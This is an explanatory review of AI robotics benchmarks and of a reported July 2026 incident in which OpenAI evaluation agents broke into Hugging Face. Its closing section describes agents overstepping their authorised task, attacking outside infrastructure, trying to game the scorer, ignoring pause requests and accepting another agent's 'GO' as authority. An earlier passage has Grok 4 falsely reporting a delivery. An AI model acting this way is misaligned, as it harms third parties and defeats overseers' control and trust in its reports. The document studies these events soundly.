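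The news article *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) attributes the 88 per cent figure to Stanford's AI Index. The figure probably comes from the BEHAVIOR challenge, where the 2025 winner failed to complete 87.6 per cent of tasks. If so, it applies to a wheeled robot in a simulator. The lowest failure rate in the challenge had dropped to 51.8 per cent by November 2026.

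### Models that also predict video

The second- and third-placed teams in 2026 used world action models, which predict future video as well as the robot's movements. IF1001 based its system on Cosmos 3, a model already trained on a large amount of video, text and action data. Like π0.5, the system starts from noise, but it turns the noise into both a short sequence of commands and the video frames it predicts will follow.

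These results give some support to LeCun's view that robots need to predict how a situation will change. He and colleagues cite experiments on other tasks in which removing video prediction from training reduced performance more than skipping it while the robot was working. The robot may therefore benefit mainly from what the network learns by predicting, without having to predict each movement in advance. But Cosmos 3 can generate detailed video, an approach LeCun considers wasteful, so its success does not support his own design.

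The comparison with vision-language-action models isn't controlled either. The teams used different amounts of computing power and many other techniques, and He and colleagues did not isolate the contribution of each.

### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar mistakes

Every task in the BEHAVIOR test also appears in the training data, although the starting positions vary. The 2025 winners could therefore remove the written instruction from π0.5 and identify each of the 50 tasks by its own learned code. This made sense for the competition, but the resulting robot could not take a request for any other chore.

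Other teams also tailored their systems to the known tasks. He and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into 17 groups and trained a small add-on network for each group, which raised the full-task success rate from 21.3 to 26.9 per cent. They later added networks for picking up, placing, opening and closing. A BEHAVIOR score therefore measures how well a robot does chores it has practised, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

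A robot can fail at a chore it was trained to do after a small change in the setup. The 2025 policy had scored 0.757 on cooking bacon, but its successor scored zero. In seven of the ten test attempts, the tray of bacon was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 centimetres below its position in every training demonstration. The lower position probably contributed to the zero score, although the robot also failed the other three attempts.

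Larchenko and colleagues reviewed videos of ten tasks from both years to see why the robot failed. Mistakes in the order of actions roughly halved, and the robot fell over less often. Poor dexterity, mostly in picking up or placing objects accurately, caused about 30 failed attempts in each year. Dexterity may still have improved, because a robot that no longer makes an early mistake reaches more of the difficult steps, where it can drop something.

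*Behavior-Skill* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing each skill separately. It restores the simulator to the moment just before a robot has to perform a skill, such as putting a bag of popcorn in a microwave, and tests only that skill. Failures were concentrated in a few skills, and those that require sustained contact with objects were persistent bottlenecks. The 50 original tasks contain about 24 skills each on average, so even small failure rates per skill compound over a task, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi.

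The weakness in contact is consistent with Brooks's argument about touch but does not prove it. The simulated grippers are not too clumsy for the tasks, because human operators completed them with the same robot. The operators had the advantage of human judgement and could correct a poor grip before it caused a failure.

Robots have had little training in correcting mistakes, because nearly all the demonstrations show successful work. A robot that makes a mistake may be in a situation it never met in training. Larchenko and colleagues found that their later policy tried to recover more often than the earlier one, and sometimes picked up a dropped object and continued, although no one had trained it to do so. They think that training on a wider range of tasks helped.

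Training robots to recover from failures can make them much more successful. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a real robot making pour-over coffee sometimes failed while handling the paper filter. When it just tried again, it completed one of the filter steps in 14 of 100 trials. With an added network that took account of what the robot had just done, it succeeded in 94. This was only one step of one task, but it suggests that some failures come from repeating the same mistake rather than from a lack of physical ability.

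### Trials in real homes

Real homes vary far more than the seven in the BEHAVIOR simulator. Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model on three chores in 30 homes that were new to the model. The company reports full success in 56 per cent of attempts, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. The comparison supports the view that a shortage of data explains much of Moravec's paradox and that recordings of people can supply some of the missing data.

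Full success in an unfamiliar home is a demanding measure, but it doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. A robot that leaves one sock on the floor fails, just like one that breaks a lamp. A buyer also can't tell from an average over 30 homes whether the robot would work about half the time in every home, or nearly always in some and hardly ever in others.

Sunday, another American company, reports a different measure for its robot Memo: the share of task time it works without remote control. In 121 folding missions across 20 homes, that share was 99.8 per cent. The rest is about seven seconds an hour, which may be enough for an operator to free a caught sleeve and save the whole mission. The measure also doesn't cover how well Memo folded the clothes.

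The companies reported both results themselves. The two percentages cannot be compared because Figure's is the share of attempts that succeeded and Sunday's is the share of time without a human operator. A more useful report would give the number of missions the robot completed to an agreed standard without any help, and any damage it caused.

It is unclear how many home robots still depend on people to control them remotely. Rivière and Denain describe individual cases. The company 1X showed its Neo robot, which costs $20,000 or $500 a month, watering plants, but the robot did not appear to be working by itself. Loki Robotics said that its cleaning robots had worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, and that many unusual situations had required remote control.

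A robot that needs remote help can still be useful, because one operator might supervise many machines. But if the operator handles the hardest moments in a trial, the results partly reflect human skill as well as the AI's ability.

### From a demonstration to dependable work

A video of a robot folding a shirt shows that the robot has done it at least once, but not how often it succeeds. In their February 2026 review, Rivière and Denain considered each robot's success rate, speed, cost and ability to handle new objects and places. They graded six household chores on a five-level scale: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validated in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment.

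| Chore | Grade | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in the laboratory | No commercial service for the full range of clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in the laboratory | The robot often failed at the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot did the whole job |
| Watering plants | Significant limits | Spills, and no tests on new plants |
| Taking out the trash | Significant limits | No robot removed the bag from an indoor bin and closed it |
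| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Only separate skills, such as grilling meat |

None of the six had reached even pilot deployment. The reviewers found that the main obstacle was transfer, the ability to handle objects, places and tasks that differ from those in training. Most companies had not tested transfer, and the reviewers advise against inferring it from a video. The robots took two to ten times as long as a person, but speed matters less in a home because someone who is out at work may not care whether the laundry takes ten minutes or an hour.

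A laundry robot's reliability depends heavily on what it has to fold. DYNA Robotics reported folding more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed a quality check. Ordinary clothes are harder to fold than towels, which are flat and much alike. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95 per cent of T-shirts and shorts but only 75 per cent of more difficult items such as jeans. However, Physical Intelligence has better evidence that its robots' skills transfer to new settings, since one of its later models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

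The BEHAVIOR results show how misleading it can be to count only the best attempts. IF1001's system completed 40.9 per cent of the public tasks on average. When He and colleagues kept only the best result for each version of a task across all their past tests, the figure rose to 79.5 per cent, which they present as an optimistic upper bound. A company that filmed every attempt and published only the successes could similarly make a robot that failed more often than not look much more capable than it was.

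Figure has shown a robot loading and unloading a dishwasher, adding detergent and starting the wash, about 40 per cent more slowly than a person. If LeCun's remark means that no AI system can load a dishwasher at all, it is out of date. But the robot handled only larger items, with no forks or knives, and by the time of the review Figure had not shown it in an unfamiliar kitchen.

LeCun's claim about learning has held up better. For most of its robot challenges, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data on each task, and its model had already trained on many other tasks. That is much less data than one might expect, but still far more than the ten minutes LeCun allowed a ten-year-old. The comparison slightly overstates how fast the child learns, since a ten-year-old has handled plates and cups for years. It also leaves out how well the skill transfers. A child who has learned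 on one dishwasher can usually load another, even if it is nearly full or the plates are an odd shape, but Rivière and Denain found that no one had tested robots on such variations.

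## Language models in control of robots

Most of the robots in the BEHAVIOR Challenge learned to move from recordings of human operators. A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra might be able to control a robot without that training, since it can already interpret camera images, make plans and write programs. Several groups have put such models, which are trained mostly on text, in control of robots to find out how much of the job they can do.

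Researchers were using language models to control robots before ChatGPT. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in April 2022. To clean up a spill, its language model would list steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill. It could not produce the arm movements for picking up a rag, which turned out to be the bigger obstacle. Vision-language-action models were one response to this problem, and they are small enough to be fast. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce a second of movement. The leading general-purpose models, which are estimated to have trillions of parameters, plan much better but respond far more slowly.

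### Levels of control

A language model produces text, so other software has to turn its output into movement. How much that software does varies enormously. Suppose a robot dog has to walk to a table:

| Level | What the language model writes | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The force for each of 12 joints, again and again | Passes the forces to the motors |
| Controller code | A program that calculates the forces from sensor readings | Runs the program many times a second |
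| Training a controller | A reward, such as points for staying upright, and a training plan | Trains a small network by trial and error |
| Commands to a trained policy | A speed and a direction | Moves the legs, using a network already trained to walk |

The model's slowness matters most under direct control. With the next two methods, the model finishes its work before the robot has to move. With a trained policy, it can take a few seconds over each command because the walking network keeps the robot dog upright in the meantime. A language model may therefore be able to control a robot at one level but not at another.

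### Delivering butter without hands

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested only the highest level of control. It used a small wheeled robot with a camera and no arms. Ready-made software mapped the building and avoided obstacles. The language model could drive a set distance, turn, take a photo, go to a point on the map, or exchange messages with people. Its job was to help deliver butter, and the benchmark tested it on five short parts of this job and on the whole delivery.

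The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for the three best models and for people:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Pick out the bag likely to contain butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
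| Plan a long route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

The human scores come from three people who operated the robot through a web page, with the same tools as the models and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the layout. Each model tried each task five times, for 30 attempts in total, and Gemini succeeded only once more than Claude. The gap between the models and people is much too wide to be due to chance.

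None of the failures resulted from poor dexterity. xAI's Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, then returned to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but turned back and forth to get a better view until it wrote "I'm lost!" When planning routes, the models tended to choose points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60 per cent score on that task to luck, because repeated failed attempts had let the robot drift around a corner.

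Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which has extra training for reasoning about the physical world, averaged only 27 per cent. The researchers conclude that such training did not help, but they also note that the model responds about as quickly as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google built it on Flash, the comparison with Pro reflects the difference in size as well as the training.

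Models also put the robot in danger. One tried to take it down a flight of stairs, and stopped attempting such things only after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. In another case, a model trying to warn people about some stairs moved the robot closer to take a picture and drove it over the edge.

### Direct control of legs and arms

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a much broader test, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026). They ran twelve models from five companies on a range of robots, most of them simulated, at all four levels of control.

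The legged robots need about 83 commands a second to stay balanced. Without written reasoning, the models produced one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command. This gave the models an advantage they would not have with a real robot, but it also means that slowness cannot explain their failures.

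The hardest robot to control was the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. No model ever got it up from the floor, whether by controlling the joints, writing code or training a controller. Newer models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

A four-legged robot was easier. Three of the Claude models wrote code that kept it balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test allowed. Claude Opus 4.6 could also balance it under direct control but could not make it stand up. Success also depended on a convenient starting position. When the researchers started the robot on its back, as they sometimes did, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

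In the grasping test, the models controlled a robot arm fixed in place, so balance was not a problem. "Direct control" was also less demanding here, because the model specified how the gripper should move and ordinary software calculated how to move the joints. After each movement, the model received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors. There were 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, with five attempts at each.

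The models fully succeeded in 0 to 5.5 per cent of attempts. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts, while MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, scores 86 per cent on the same benchmark, according to Understanding Robots. But the newer Claude models got further before failing, and were more likely to reach, touch and grasp the right object.

Writing out more reasoning before each action made little difference to how most of the models performed, whereas reasoning models made rapid progress in mathematics. Berman and colleagues suggest that the extra planning may interfere with quick reactions.

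### What a trained controller adds

The models succeeded far more often when they could rely on a network already trained to move a robot arm than when they controlled the arm directly. In one set of tests, MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But every combination still did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overruled it when it was right. Mythos Preview, the best at direct control, overruled correct proposals more often than some weaker models did.

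Three new tasks tested supervision better, because MolmoAct failed at all of them on its own. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed MolmoAct's suggestions much less often on these tasks than on the familiar ones, and sometimes succeeded. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 followed them about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, which suggests that they could not distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. A supervisor may therefore help on unfamiliar tasks, even if it lowers performance on familiar ones.

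With a trained walking policy, the models could also guide the four-legged robot through simple mazes and searches. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven such tasks. In one, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command in advance. It did well after a single practice run, but on a harder course neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded even after twenty practice runs. They had probably learned one sequence of commands without learning how to plan sequences in general.

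Two simple aids helped a great deal. A compass reading in degrees improved walking scores for every model tested. With the arm, the model could move a cursor over the gripper camera's image to identify an object and measure its distance. On ten arm tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. Depth maps, which contain much the same information spread across the whole image, had almost no effect.

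Telling the models where objects were, without telling them anything new about how objects behave, raised the success rate from 6 to 32 per cent. A large part of their difficulty must therefore have been in locating objects precisely. But about two-thirds of attempts still failed, so this was clearly not the only difficulty.

Trials with a real robot dog exposed similar problems. Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and drove the robot quickly toward the door. Opus 4.6, using a crosshair drawn on the camera image, reasoned that a small trash can was safely to the left. The can was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model got the robot all the way around the office hallway.

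### Programming a robot dog

Models did much better at setting a robot up than at steering it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally with no human steering. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball without human steering.

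Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| | Total time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
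| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

These tasks were mainly about software, such as connecting to the camera and detecting the ball. People had lost hours to misleading advice online and to choosing among several ways to connect. The robot dog already had a walking controller, so the experiment did not test low-level movement. There were only two human teams, and the comparison might look different against experienced roboticists.

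Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked it in roughly the right direction, but could not correct course well enough. The volunteers could do this with a hand-held controller after some practice, because they saw at once when the ball went off course and adjusted. One of the researchers, who had more robotics experience, wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the hardware was capable.

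### GPT-6 Astra and the price of waiting

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two months after Anthropic's broader study, and the model was far better at direct control. Robocurve, an independent group that evaluates robots, tested models on putting a block in a bowl. Understanding Robots reports that the success rate rose from 5 per cent with Claude Fable 5 to 95 per cent with Astra.

Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialised robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* breaks down the results by task. Astra did very well on tasks that needed some knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. It struggled with precise work, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised models did better. If the benchmark had included a couple more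 precision tasks, Astra might not have ranked first.

Speed remained a serious problem. Astra pauses for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Anthropic's Opus 5 completed a harder version of the block task, in which a piece of paper covered the bowl, but took seven minutes, compared with seven seconds for a specialised model.

Better software can recover some of this time. In another Robocurve test, Astra used physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. The testers then added tools that let it change the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for a new response after each. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, gives the results:

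| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of the model per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The model was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the harness, as did much of Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3. Even so, four minutes and nearly $13 is a lot of time and money to stand up three bottles.

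### A humanoid with five practice runs

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduces AA-Robotics-Sim, the benchmark closest to LeCun's claim about the dishwasher. It tests whether a model can learn a chore from a little practice. It follows AA-Robotics, an October test in which models controlled physical robot arms in the company's laboratory.

The new test puts nine models in charge of a simulated Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that no model could get to stand up in Anthropic's study. This time a separate controller keeps the robot balanced, and the language model directs it by writing and running code. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice runs and can save notes and code. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each one with only the saved files.

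GPT-6.2 Astra came first, scoring 71.0 out of 100 with partial credit and completing 61 of its 100 test runs in full. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and completed 43. Both models had improved quickly. Their September versions, the original GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 46.1 and 29.1.

Forty of the 61 successes came from four tasks, which makes the total less impressive as a measure of housework. In these tasks, Astra had to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus, fit a part onto a cart and walk to a goal without disturbing any packages, and it succeeded every time.

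Every model did very badly at the two most familiar chores. Each model had ten attempts at moving a dish from a table to a dishwasher rack, and only five of the 90 attempts ended with the dish in the rack. No model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Grasping seems to be the main difficulty. Laurente-Ticong reports that in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. This method does not work for a sock. In a separate trial with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite having information that it was fragile.

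These results support LeCun's claim about learning to load a dishwasher, at least for the best general-purpose models of late 2026. They are weaker evidence for his explanation, because the models may have failed only at placing the simulated fingers accurately.

Another benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, separates planning from the limits of a body more clearly. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* describes its 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. In one version, the models control free-floating grippers and a camera that can move anywhere. Fable 5.2 finished five jobs, Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In the other version, the models control a simulated robot whose two arms have normal limits on reach and movement, and none of the nine models finished any job.

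Both versions require the same planning, so the constraints of a body themselves make the work harder. Yet even with floating grippers, the best model failed at 11 of the 16 jobs. Failures compound over a long job, as in the Tower of Hanoi. When the testers split the work into 80 short tasks and set up the starting position for each, Fable 5.2 completed 46.

### Fourteen household tasks, and how they were chosen

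Language models can control robots much better with more practice and better tools. In their entry to the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra for 14 of the 100 household tasks. It averaged a partial-credit score of 0.639 on those tasks, compared with 0.108 for the team's learned policy.

Astra first practised each task in the simulator, using scenes that were not part of the test. It listed the difficult parts, such as opening a door, and worked on one at a time. It could save the scene just before a difficult part, attempt that part, check which goals it had met, and return to the saved point. After repeated failures, it compared its movements with a human demonstration. It wrote down the exact commands that worked. The team then froze the whole conversation and the notes, and each test run began from a fresh copy of both.

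In the test, Astra wrote short programs that used three tools. One returned camera images, another gave any pixel's position in space, and the third moved the robot towards a stated goal. Ordinary software calculated the joint movements 30 times a second. The team found that improving these tools mattered more than rewording the prompts. An earlier version estimated positions from the images alone and missed its grasps by centimetres, much like the models in Anthropic's tests without the cursor.

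Larchenko and colleagues chose the 14 tasks for Astra after practising 27. They picked tasks on which the learned policy was weak and Astra had done better in their trials, or on which the policy scored about zero and there was little to lose. The comparison between 0.639 and 0.108 therefore does not show that Astra is six times as good at housework.

This is a selection effect. If two controllers are equally good overall but each is strong on a different half of the tasks, comparing them only on the first controller's half will make that controller look far better. Luck can add to the effect when tasks are chosen using short trials, because some will be chosen after an unusually good run.

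For a competition, choosing tasks this way was sensible, since the aim was the highest total score. A fairer measure of what Astra added is the effect on all 100 tasks:

14/100 × (0.639 − 0.108) ≈ 0.074

That would raise the overall score from 0.392, for the learned policy alone, to about 0.466. The actual entry scored 0.446 because the team had time to include only 106 of Astra's 140 test runs. On the 86 tasks that Astra did not take over, the learned policy averaged about 0.44, and the results do not show whether Astra would have done better.

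Still, the selection cannot fully explain Astra's results, because Astra made real progress on tasks that a policy trained on thousands of demonstrations could hardly do. It scored 1.0 on installing smoke detectors, compared with 0.10 for the policy. It had trouble with pouring and other fast movements, and sometimes knocked things over. The simulation paused while Astra worked out each step, and a typical run took 17 times as long as the simulated time and cost tens of dollars.

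The team also tried a mixed system, in which the learned policy controlled the robot and Astra took over briefly when the policy got stuck. They found no gain they could attribute to Astra's help. After each takeover, control went back to a policy that still could not do the difficult step.

Qu, Chen and Zhang (2026) avoided this kind of selection in *Robo Harness* by using the first ten tasks from the 2025 challenge. In their system, a language model marks points on a camera image, such as the handle of a cup, and specifies how the gripper should line up with them. Software then tracks the points and plans the movement. With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had no extra training on robot data, the system scored 44.5 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for the best of four learned policies. It beat all four on six of the ten tasks.

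However, people wrote a separate prompt for every task, with the steps to follow and things to avoid, so the language model did less of the planning than the result suggests. The researchers also ran only five attempts per task, half the usual number. Their paper cites CaP-X, a 2026 study which found that models performed worse when they had fewer human-designed software tools to call on.

### Whether the old objections still hold

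In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola (2026), a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that researchers should now take seriously the possibility that language models will soon be competent at controlling robots in general. He says most researchers had doubted this because the models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence, and did not understand causes and physical behaviour well enough. He cites the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for the second objection and LeCun for the third, and thinks all three are "starting to melt away" with models such as Fable and Astra.

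Isola is mainly interested in how quickly the ability to control robots could spread. Giving a robot intelligence now usually means fitting a custom model to that type of machine, which takes a lot of work. A language model running in a data centre could instead use any robot with an internet connection, much as it uses a calculator or a web browser. Updating the model would improve all those robots at once, without changing their hardware. Isola notes that the same connection might also let hackers in.

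He accepts that robots controlled by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. They respond slowly because the models take time to generate text and the commands travel over the internet. They may also be too unreliable for work where safety matters. He expects researchers to overcome these limits but gives no date.

Other researchers disagree about how much of a robot's work large models will do. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that a single large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that models like Astra will take over, because they react too slowly to sudden changes and are too large to run on a robot. A robot that depended on one would need a smaller onboard model in case the connection failed.

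The evidence on speed favours Shen for now. Every strong result with direct control came from either a simulator that paused for the model or a task in which nothing changed while the model was working. A model can take seven minutes to move a stationary block, but not to catch a falling glass. If Robocurve's jump from 5 to 95 per cent is typical, spatial intelligence has improved most, although the dishes and laundry tasks show that much is still missing.

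LeCun's view, that language models are a dead end and robots need world models, is the hardest to judge. He would expect the failures at pouring and at handling a fragile dish. But models that had the right plan and lacked precise control would also fail at these tasks, and few of these tests distinguish between the two explanations.

The rapid gains count against the idea of a dead end, at least for now, because Astra is still a general-purpose model of the kind LeCun criticises. They do not show that training on text alone was enough, since, as Isola points out, these systems now work with much more than language. If Astra's spatial skill came from training on images, video or 3D models, LeCun would be partly right about what was missing. A direct comparison would test Astra and a world model such as V-JEPA 2 in real time, with the same robot arm and the same unfamiliar objects.

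## Computer attacks and AI research, which need no body

Robots controlled by language models still miss their grasps and respond slowly, but a program can attack another computer over a network without hands or quick reactions. Some researchers have treated the models' poor understanding of the physical world as a reason not to fear them yet, but this follows only if dangerous tasks require the abilities the models lack.

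### The argument from the house cat

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people needed to learn to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied on X that the field first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes the post and lists what he thinks cats have and AI lacks: an internal picture of how the physical world works, memory that lasts, and at least a limited ability to reason and plan. That October the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI might soon become powerful enough to endanger people. Mind Matters and TechSpot both quote his answer, "complete B.S."

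In its strongest form, the argument is that a system can do serious harm by itself only if it can pursue a goal through many steps as the situation changes. This takes a model of the world, a memory and the ability to plan. If current systems have less of all three than a cat, and cats are no threat to civilization, then current systems are not yet dangerous.

The comparison with a cat is the argument's weak point because it puts all abilities on one scale. A cat judges a jump far better than any language model could, but it can't read a database manual. LeCun was also answering a question about threats to humanity as a whole, so an attack on one company would not prove him wrong. It could, however, refute the broader claim that systems with such a poor understanding of the world cannot do serious harm.

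Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a milder argument. According to Prospect, they expect AI to take decades, not months, to transform most fields, even if the models keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, such as language models, from the products built on it, such as an AI code editor, and from the gradual adoption of those products. Hospital systems that predict conditions such as sepsis have often failed in real use, and self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

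If this friction slows useful applications, it might slow harmful ones too, depending on its source. Some friction comes from people who have to approve a new system, such as hospital managers, and an attacker does not ask for their approval. Friction also comes from the difficulty of real situations, which an attacker faces too.

### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent (a model that works through a long task by itself with tools such as a command line) received a program with a known weakness. It had to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

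Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

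OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took full control of at least one server and obtained some internal data. Over the following week, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They used several previously unknown security flaws, so they were not just repeating attacks from their training data.

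The agents also divided the work among themselves, and some assigned tasks to others. One agent with little of its computing budget left passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, although it ran no experiment to check this. But agents also sometimes ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work.

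The message board supplied some of what LeCun says the models lack. A single model retains nothing after its run ends, but the board kept its discoveries for the other agents. No single agent had to plan the whole attack. In earlier cases, such as the million-move Tower of Hanoi, people built the software that made up for a model's weaknesses. Here the agents created a shared memory and divided the work themselves, using what was available to them.

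### An attack that could not raise the score

At first the attack looked like an attempt to steal the test answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scoring program to also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about the scoring program and how to trick it.

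METR had AI software classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The software found interest in the scoring program in 97 cases and in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It classified the scoring program as the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might have wanted earlier attempts to see how they were scored. METR did not check the classifications in detail, and an agent's written reasoning may not fully reflect why it acted.

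The agents were wrong about the scoring program. OpenAI's version did not check how they had obtained a flag, so the flags they already had would have passed. According to OpenAI, the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, whereas a sensible employee with an impossible assignment would tell the manager.

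LeCun could fairly cite all this as evidence that such systems understand their situation badly, since they spent days on a plan that rested on a false belief and could not have helped them. This poor understanding helped cause the attack, because an agent with better judgement would have submitted the flag or reported that the task was impossible.

### Knowing the limit and ignoring it

Ignorance of what they were allowed to do does not fully explain the agents' behaviour. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

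Some agents refused to take part. One noted that others were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical". Another stopped because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure. Then a different agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated the message as authorization, although the sender had no authority to give it. On another occasion, after they had already broken into other systems, the agents decided not to email a dataset's owner to ask for access because they considered it social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system.

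Models that recommended walking to the car wash often knew the relevant fact but failed to use it. Many of the agents even stated the limit on their task and then carried on anyway. They would probably have done well on a written test of the rules, but their answers would have revealed little about how they would act after days of failure, among hundreds of other agents doing the same thing.

The danger from products already on sale may be smaller than the incident suggests. OpenAI had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are the company's own, and it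 had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring.

OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, and the investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The friction that Narayanan and Kapoor describe slowed the attackers less than one might have hoped, and it also slowed the defence. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they decided they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut them off. The agents moved from one discovery to the next in hours, while the people responsible had to notice a warning, work out what it meant and agree on what to do.

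### A simulated network without defenders

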